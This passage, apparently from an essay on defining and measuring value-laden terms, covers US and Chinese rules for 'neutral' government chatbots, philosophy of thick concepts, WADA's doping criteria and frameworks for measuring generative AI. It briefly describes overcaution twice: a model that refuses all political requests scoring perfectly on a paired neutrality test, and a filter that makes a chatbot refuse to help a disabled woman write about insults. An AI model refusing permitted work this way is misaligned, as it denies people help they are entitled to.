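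Neutrality could also mean reflecting public opinion. If 70 per cent of voters wanted a higher minimum wage, a model that was neutral in this sense would give that side more room and do badly on the paired test. A model that refused every political request would score 100 per cent, because it would treat both sides alike. The Chinese standard prevents this with its bank of questions that a model should answer. OMB mentions measuring helpfulness, but it sets no pass mark for helpfulness or for bias.

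Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for demanding little scrutiny of existing contracts. Chinese developers also do most of their own testing, but they know officials will test the model afterwards. OMB could reply that the order directed it to avoid "over-prescription" and leave companies free to comply in different ways. This reply has some merit, because a single federal test of political opinions would give the government more influence over model output. Without such a test, however, two agencies could buy the same model under different ideas of neutrality, and each could say it had followed the guidance.

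### The contract terms of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, tried to write the principles into its contracts. It published a draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the draft prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and let the government run automated tests and suspend a system that failed to comply. It also barred contractors from refusing certain work because of their own discretionary policies, so a company could have to give up its own value choices without knowing which ones the government wanted.

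The GSA published a revised draft on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main targets.

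By early October the GSA had issued the clause, effective October 19. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the model is now capped at 25 per cent of the order.

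But the government may still test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. Officials could check whether content was "unsolicited" by comparing the answer with the question, but the meaning of "ideological" is as disputed as before, and the clause no longer exempts judgements that a developer had disclosed. The GSA has removed a value-laden rule that contractors had to follow but kept its power to act on the same kind of judgement. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved by the new clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

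### Whether it helps to state the value

The Chinese rule is easier to apply than the American one because testers have a list of forbidden content, banks of questions and, above all, a single authority whose opinions everybody knows. The words "core socialist values" help little, and without these aids "harmony" would be no easier to apply than "neutrality". Specific detail also helped in the American texts, though on a smaller scale. "Such as DEI" was the most one-sided phrase in the order's definition of neutrality, but it was also the easiest to apply because the order listed some of the concepts it meant by DEI. OMB's guidance left the phrase out, which made it sound fairer but gave agencies less help in judging an answer about mortgages.

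Stating a value in a rule also lets opponents see what to attack. Anyone can read that the Chinese standard protects a political system and that the American order is aimed at DEI. If a rule requires only neutrality, a company that loses a contract has to argue that an official was biased, while the official may sincerely believe that she only removed someone else's bias.

Opponents' ability to act on what they see in the rules depends on more than the wording. American companies objected publicly to the GSA's drafts, and the agency changed them. In China, Alibaba publicly asked for looser controls on training data in 2024, but it accepted national security as a "red line" and argued only about how to regulate the rest. Disputing the values themselves would be much riskier, and a chatbot that helped someone write a case against the socialist system could fail the test.

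## Ways of separating description from judgement in a definition

Officials could more easily decide whether a chatbot is "neutral" if the word were defined by a description they could check, without implying approval. Drafters have several ways to do something like this. Some philosophers, however, argue that it cannot work for thick concepts, which combine description and judgement, because nobody can see what the description covers without understanding the judgement.

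### The argument that thick concepts cannot be split

The philosopher John McDowell published the best-known version of this argument in 1981. If the meaning of "cruel" consisted of a description plus a condemnation of whatever fits it, an outsider could learn the description and ignore the condemnation. An inspector who saw nothing wrong with hurting animals could study a hundred convictions for cruelty, work out what the cases had in common, and sort the next hundred exactly as a court would. McDowell thought that no outsider could do this without understanding why people care about the cases they group together. He concluded that such a word contains no separate description that covers exactly the right cases.

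Hilary Putnam defended a similar view in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). "Causing great suffering" is not an adequate description of cruelty. Surgeons caused great suffering before anaesthetics existed, but they were not usually cruel, and someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person to waste their talent may be cruel without causing any obvious pain. The inspector could add an exception for surgeons and a clause about talent, but only because someone who already understood cruelty had shown him where the description failed.

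Bernard Williams accepted McDowell's argument but did not think an outsider had to share a community's values. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required an anthropologist only to "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste". She can reject the sexual morality behind the word as long as she can see things as its users do.

This makes the argument less of a problem for regulators. Opponents often understand each other's values well, so they may apply a thick word in the same way if a rule tells them whose understanding to follow. For example, a tester who disliked the Chinese government could still predict which answers it would consider harmful to the national image.

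If McDowell is right, a drafter who replaces "cruel" with a list of conditions will get some unforeseen cases wrong, however long the list. A legislature can keep the word and rely on judges who understand its point, or it can stipulate a description and accept some mistakes, as it does with a speed limit. McDowell's argument doesn't rule out the second choice, because a statute doesn't have to match ordinary usage.

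### Two replies and what they mean for drafting

McDowell's argument refutes only theories on which the description alone determines what a word covers. The judgement could be a separate part of the meaning and still help to determine what the word covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts describes an analysis of this kind by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. They suggest that calling a distribution of wealth just means saying that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, which would make any distribution good. The analysis does not name these features, so an outsider who understands the descriptive part knows that the word applies to distributions, but cannot tell which ones are just without knowing which features make a distribution good.

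Their analysis of courage also puts a judgement inside the description. A courageous person accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so identifying courageous acts requires a view on which goals are good. ISO/IEC Guide 51's definition of safety has the same structure, because applying it requires a view on which risks are tolerable. Drafters who accept this kind of analysis can write the description and the judgement separately, but they still have to say who makes the judgement.

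Pekka Väyrynen replies that the judgement is not part of a thick word's meaning. Most people who use the word share a certain attitude, and because everyone knows this, listeners take the attitude for granted. His evidence includes how people avoid words they object to. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", "Isolde isn't chaste" or "Is Isolde chaste?" If approval were part of what the first sentence asserts, the denial and the question should not convey it.

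Other evidence suggests that the judgement is part of the word's meaning. It sounds contradictory to call an act cruel and "not bad in any way for it", which is easy to explain if "cruel" partly means that the act is bad. The philosopher Brent Kyle also offers a different explanation for why someone who thinks that sexual restraint deserves no praise may be reluctant to ask whether Isolde is chaste. Asking suggests that she might be, and that person may not accept even that.

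On Väyrynen's view, a purely descriptive definition of "enhancement" would leave out none of the word's meaning. But readers would still hear the judgement, even in sentences that deny that the word applies. For example, a campaigner who objects to the word "abnormal" will not be satisfied by an official letter saying that her child is not abnormal. This view supports Guide 51's advice to write "slip resistant" instead of "safe", since the plainer term carries less approval.

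Experiments by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter suggest that speakers can cancel the judgement a word conveys more easily when the word is positive than when it is negative. If the same holds for legal terms, stipulating a neutral meaning would work better for "enhancement" than for "unsafe" or "dangerous".

### Harmful dysfunction

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield defined mental disorder as "harmful dysfunction", which puts the description and the judgement into separate conditions. A dysfunction occurs when a mechanism in the body or mind fails to do what evolution selected it to do, which Wakefield treats as a question of biological fact. The dysfunction is harmful if it is bad for the person by the standards of their culture, which is a value judgement.

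Under Wakefield's definition, a disorder must involve both a failed mechanism and harm. Fused toes result from a fault in development but usually do no harm, so they are not a disorder. In 1851 an American doctor, Samuel Cartwright, claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. Slave owners considered running away harmful, but no mechanism in the slaves had failed. Wakefield can therefore say that Cartwright was wrong about the facts as well as about the morality of slavery.

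Under this definition, the short boy Carl has no disorder, however miserable he is, because his pituitary gland works. Nate's gland does not work, but his condition is a disorder only if it harms him. If he is otherwise healthy, and Allen is right that short young people generally have no more psychological problems than others, Nate may have a dysfunction without a disorder. An insurer who disagreed would have to argue that being short is bad in itself or leads to some other harm, so the dispute would plainly be about harm.

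The factual condition is hard to apply because biologists often do not know what evolution selected a mental mechanism to do. If low mood helped our ancestors give up hopeless efforts, some depression is a mechanism working as it should; otherwise it may be a fault. The evidence is thin, so people who want insurers to pay for treatment can choose whichever account suits them, which brings a value judgement back into the condition that was meant to be factual. Under the other condition, a person could acquire or lose a disorder by moving to a country with different standards.

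### Two criteria out of three

Sports authorities combine description and judgement in a different way. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) keeps a list of substances and methods that athletes may not use. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), it considers a substance for the list if the substance meets any two of three criteria:

- It enhances sporting performance or has the potential to.
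- It poses an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health.
- Its use violates "the spirit of sport".

World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List* describes the same rule for the current list, which WADA's executive committee approves each September. The first two criteria are mostly descriptive and the third is openly evaluative. A simple count shows when the third one matters. If a substance both enhances performance and endangers health, it already qualifies. If it does neither, it cannot qualify, however strongly officials disapprove of it. The spirit of sport therefore decides the matter only when a substance meets exactly one of the other two criteria. (The Code has a separate rule for substances that hide the use of others.)

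Cannabis is one such case. A comment in the Code names marijuana as a substance that athletes are more likely to have used for a purpose other than performance. Suppose officials find no sporting benefit but accept that the drug poses some risk to health. Cannabis then qualifies only if using it violates the spirit of sport, which WADA describes as the ethical pursuit of excellence by perfecting each athlete's "natural talents". The Code illustrates this with thirteen values, including solidarity, courage, honesty, and fun and joy. One official may think an athlete who smokes cannabis lacks discipline, while another may think that how she relaxes has nothing to do with sport. Several of the thirteen values are themselves thick concepts, so the Code is explaining one value word with others.

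WADA reviewed the status of cannabis in 2022, after a positive test kept the American sprinter Sha'Carri Richardson out of the Tokyo Olympics. It kept the ban on using the drug in competition, and its experts concluded that this use violated the spirit of sport.

The criteria also overlap. Someone could argue that any substance that enhances performance is contrary to the perfection of "natural talents", and therefore meets the third criterion as well as the first. The 2021 edition also listed health among the values that make up the spirit of sport, so a health risk could count twice. The 2027 edition moves health to a separate list of values "embedded in anti-doping programs", which makes this double counting harder to justify.

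Another change makes the factual criteria less independent of WADA. The 2021 edition referred to scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience in its criteria on enhancing performance and endangering health. The February 2026 text refers instead to "WADA's determination", made after consulting an expert group. WADA's *Summary of Major Changes* for the second draft includes this article. The practical difference may be small, since WADA already decided "in its sole discretion" whether a substance met two criteria, and experts will presumably still read the studies. But all three criteria are now worded as determinations by WADA.

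Neither factual criterion has a threshold. A substance could have a "potential" health risk even if it harmed only one user in a million, and a "potential" to enhance performance even if nobody had measured an effect. Athletes cannot challenge WADA's decision to put a substance on the list, and the article does not require WADA to announce which two criteria the substance met. Outsiders can use separate criteria to see where a value judgement entered a decision, but only if somebody publishes the result for each criterion.

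### Stating what each choice implies

Someone can list the available definitions and explain what follows from choosing each, instead of writing a better one. Kasper Raus and colleagues do this in *On defining moral enhancement* for interventions that aim to improve how people act or reason morally. They discuss an imaginary prisoner, Jack, who has molested a child and, even after long therapy, does not see that this was wrong. Surgeons sedate him against his will and implant a chip that will stop him from doing it again.

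Tom Douglas defines a moral enhancement as an intervention that we can expect to leave someone with morally better motives or behaviour, so Jack's chip qualifies. John Harris would call it behaviour control, because Jack understands right and wrong no better than before. Nicholas Agar reserves the term for raising people above the human norm, which makes the chip at most a kind of therapy. All three could agree on what the chip does, and none of their labels settles whether the operation was justified. The labels still matter politically, since a government that wanted to chemically castrate sex offenders would find the policy easier to defend as "moral enhancement" than as "behaviour control".

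Some definitions rule out an objection in advance, as critics complained of the welfarist account. Harris counts an intervention as an enhancement only if it has the right effect, so a supporter could praise the record of moral enhancement without mentioning the failures. This definition would also be awkward for a licensing agency, which would have to know whether a treatment worked before knowing whether the agency's rules applied.

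Definitions can also differ in whether individuals or humanity as a whole must improve. Raus and colleagues imagine a law that forbids clinics from implanting embryos with genes linked to antisocial personality disorder. Society might become better behaved, but the law would not improve any individual, because it changes which people are born. Douglas's definition does not cover this law, but a definition that refers to humanity's moral character might.

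Raus and colleagues summarize the choices under six headings. Five offer two options each, and the other offers four, since a definition can require better behaviour, better moral reasoning, either or both. If the choices are independent, they allow 2⁵ × 4 = 128 definitions. Raus and colleagues do not recommend any of them. They think it is impossible to remove every normative element from a definition of moral enhancement, and ask authors to state their moral position and how it affects the definition they use.

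This is good advice for philosophers, who can each use the term differently as long as they explain it. A legislature has to choose one definition, and the taxonomy doesn't determine which one. It would be more useful to a committee as a checklist, because members could vote separately on each question, such as whether a law should cover failed treatments, and record their reasons.

### A formula for the degree of enhancement

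Scientists might hope to avoid such votes by measuring enhancement. Cassioli and Balconi (2023), in *Degree of enhancement*, propose a formula that they say can apply to any enhancer. In slightly simplified notation, the degree of enhancement is

(1 + *E*) × (1 + the sum of *k* × *g* / *p* for every measured ability or trait).

Here *g* is the proportional change in an ability, such as 0.10 for a test score that rises by 10 per cent, and *k* is the weight given to that ability. The weights add up to 1. *p* is the chance that someone from a chosen population could reach the same level without the enhancer, so a change counts for more if few people could match it. *E* is the change in how the person rates the experience. A pill that has no effect gets a score of 1.

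The memory pill in the imaginary licensing rule raises test scores by 10 per cent. Suppose that it also reduces sleep by 10 per cent, that *p* is 0.5 for both changes, and that users rate the experience the same as before.

| Weight on memory | Weight on sleep | Degree of enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Because the formula does not supply the weights, two officials who accept every measurement can disagree about whether the pill leaves its users better or worse off than a placebo would. Cassioli and Balconi mention that a drug company might set every weight to zero except the one for concentration, because that is the effect it wants to measure.

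Hofmann would point out that the user also has to decide whether "more" is "better". The user could count more vivid memories of embarrassing episodes as a gain or a loss in the sum.

The choice of population can change the result just as much. Suppose a drug improves a cyclist's performance by 5 per cent, and only 5 per cent of his rivals can match the new level without it. With all the weight on performance, the drug contributes 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 to the sum. If doping then spreads until half of his rivals reach that level, the same 5 per cent improvement contributes only 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Cassioli and Balconi accept that a common enhancer becomes the benchmark. But if a sports authority used the formula to decide which drugs to ban, a drug would count as less of an enhancement as more athletes used it.

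The formula also has a mathematical problem, because Cassioli and Balconi do not fix a scale for the ratings of experience. If a user's rating falls by two points on a ten-point scale, the first bracket is 1 − 2 = −1, and every further gain in performance lowers the total. A different scale would avoid this, but whoever chose it would be deciding how much weight to give enjoyment relative to performance.

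Cassioli and Balconi call enhancement "value-charged" in their opening lines and describe their own measure as "theoretically meaningful but empirically fragile". Their formula still depends on value judgements, but it gives each one its own symbol. If an agency published its weights, critics could recalculate the result with their own, whereas readers could mistake the agency's judgement for a measurement if it published only the final figure of 1.12.

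### Mixed claims and the people they affect

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls statements like "growth hormone improves short boys' well-being" "mixed claims", because they state a causal or statistical relation but contain at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgement. Values help to determine what a mixed claim means, so even a perfect trial would not remove them. This differs from Rudner's argument, in which values come in because the evidence is uncertain.

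Researchers could avoid mixed claims by replacing "well-being" with "score on this questionnaire". Alexandrova does not think they should, because people fund and read such research to find out what makes lives go better. Parents who ask whether injections will help their son care about his questionnaire score only if it reflects something about his life.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she instead advises researchers to make the value premises in their measures explicit and to check whether their findings depend on disputed ones. If the findings do, researchers should discuss those premises with the people concerned. The memory pill shows how such a check might work. With the figures above, it scores more than 1 whenever memory gets more than half of the weight. If everyone in a dispute gave memory at least 60 per cent, they could agree that the pill was an enhancement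 without agreeing on the exact weight. If some gave more weight to sleep than to memory, they would need to discuss values before running another trial.

*Democratising Measurement* (2022), by Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, develops the last piece of advice. They argue that researchers who study a thick concept can treat it as a technical term or make the value judgement themselves, but for public policy they should leave the judgement to a legitimate process that includes the people affected. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. Researchers, its staff and people with experience of hardship worked together on what "thriving" should mean for the charity and how to measure it.

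Unlike the other methods, involving the people affected in choosing a measure draws on the knowledge of those who live with the problem, who may know about harms that no expert would think to measure. It also addresses the objection that scientists have no special authority over values. Once the participants have agreed on a measure, an official can apply it whether or not she would have chosen it.

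It is hard to decide who the affected people are. A panel on growth hormone could include short boys and their parents, but the injections also affect boys who would become the shortest in their class, and everyone who pays insurance premiums. Whoever selects the panel can influence its answer. A definition that suits one charity's clients may not suit another's, which makes the two charities hard to compare. A national regulator needs a measure that also works for people who were not on the panel.

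### From a background concept to a measurement

In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure that allows for such discussions before anyone designs a test. They adapt a four-level framework from political science to AI systems that generate text or images, and illustrate it with the task of measuring how much a chatbot's answers demean social groups.

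| Level | Example | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by text that demeans any social group | What the measurement is for |
| Systematized concept | The number of times an answer uses certain patterns, such as likening women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to an animal, an object or a disease | Which groups and patterns to include, and how to combine the counts |
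| Measurement instruments | Guidelines and training for the people who count the patterns, and a procedure for adding up the results | Who does the counting, and how |
| Measurements | A number for each answer | Which answers to collect |

Most of the value judgements belong in the step from the first level to the second. After that step, two annotators who disagree about whether a joke about older workers is harmless can both count how often it likens them to furniture. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar order, in which companies set a risk threshold before a capability threshold.

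A judgement can easily go unnoticed in the rule for combining the counts. In the example, the researchers add them up, so an answer that likens older workers to furniture three times scores 3, and one that likens disabled people to a disease once scores 1. This treats every pattern as equally demeaning. Someone who thinks the second answer is far worse can accept the counts but object to the equal weighting. She can do so because the rule is written at the second level, in words that don't require any knowledge of software.

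Wallach and colleagues want people outside computer science to take part at this stage, including policymakers and members of the groups concerned. A reviewer with a disability might point out, for instance, that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". This roughly fits McDowell's argument. An outsider who had learned from earlier examples that demeaning text likens people to animals and objects would probably not expect a compliment to count as demeaning. Someone who understands what the word "demeaning" is meant to condemn can apply it to the new case, and the drafters can then add a description of that case to the list.

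Many existing tests go from the background concept to the instrument without a precise definition in between. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, relied on paid online workers who had only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counted as one, and they may have decided differently from one another. Similarly, anyone testing whether a model reproduces its training data has to choose how long a passage must be to count as a "piece" of the data, perhaps 30 or 50 tokens (short fragments of text). A court could later rely on the resulting figure in a copyright case without knowing that anyone had made this choice.

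The framework also includes seven ways of checking whether a measurement is valid. One is to compare the results with measurements of something different, such as hostile text, to check that the test does not merely detect anger. Another is to consider the effects of using the results. If a company blocks every answer with a high score, the chatbot may refuse to help a disabled woman write about insults she has received. The count would be accurate, but using it this way would harm someone it was meant to protect.

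The procedure does not guarantee a fair choice of groups or patterns, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. They also expect the systematized concept to change because of cost and feasibility. Such changes are often reasonable, but they let a company drop a pattern because counting it is expensive and then present the shorter list as its considered view of what is demeaning. Recording each revision and the reason for it would make that harder.

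The American guidance on "neutral" chatbots suggests paired prompts as an instrument but offers almost nothing at the second level. An agency could first write, for example, that a model should give equal help to both sides of any question on which the two main parties' platforms differ. Critics would ask what should happen when one platform contradicts settled science, and the agency could answer them before rejecting any product.
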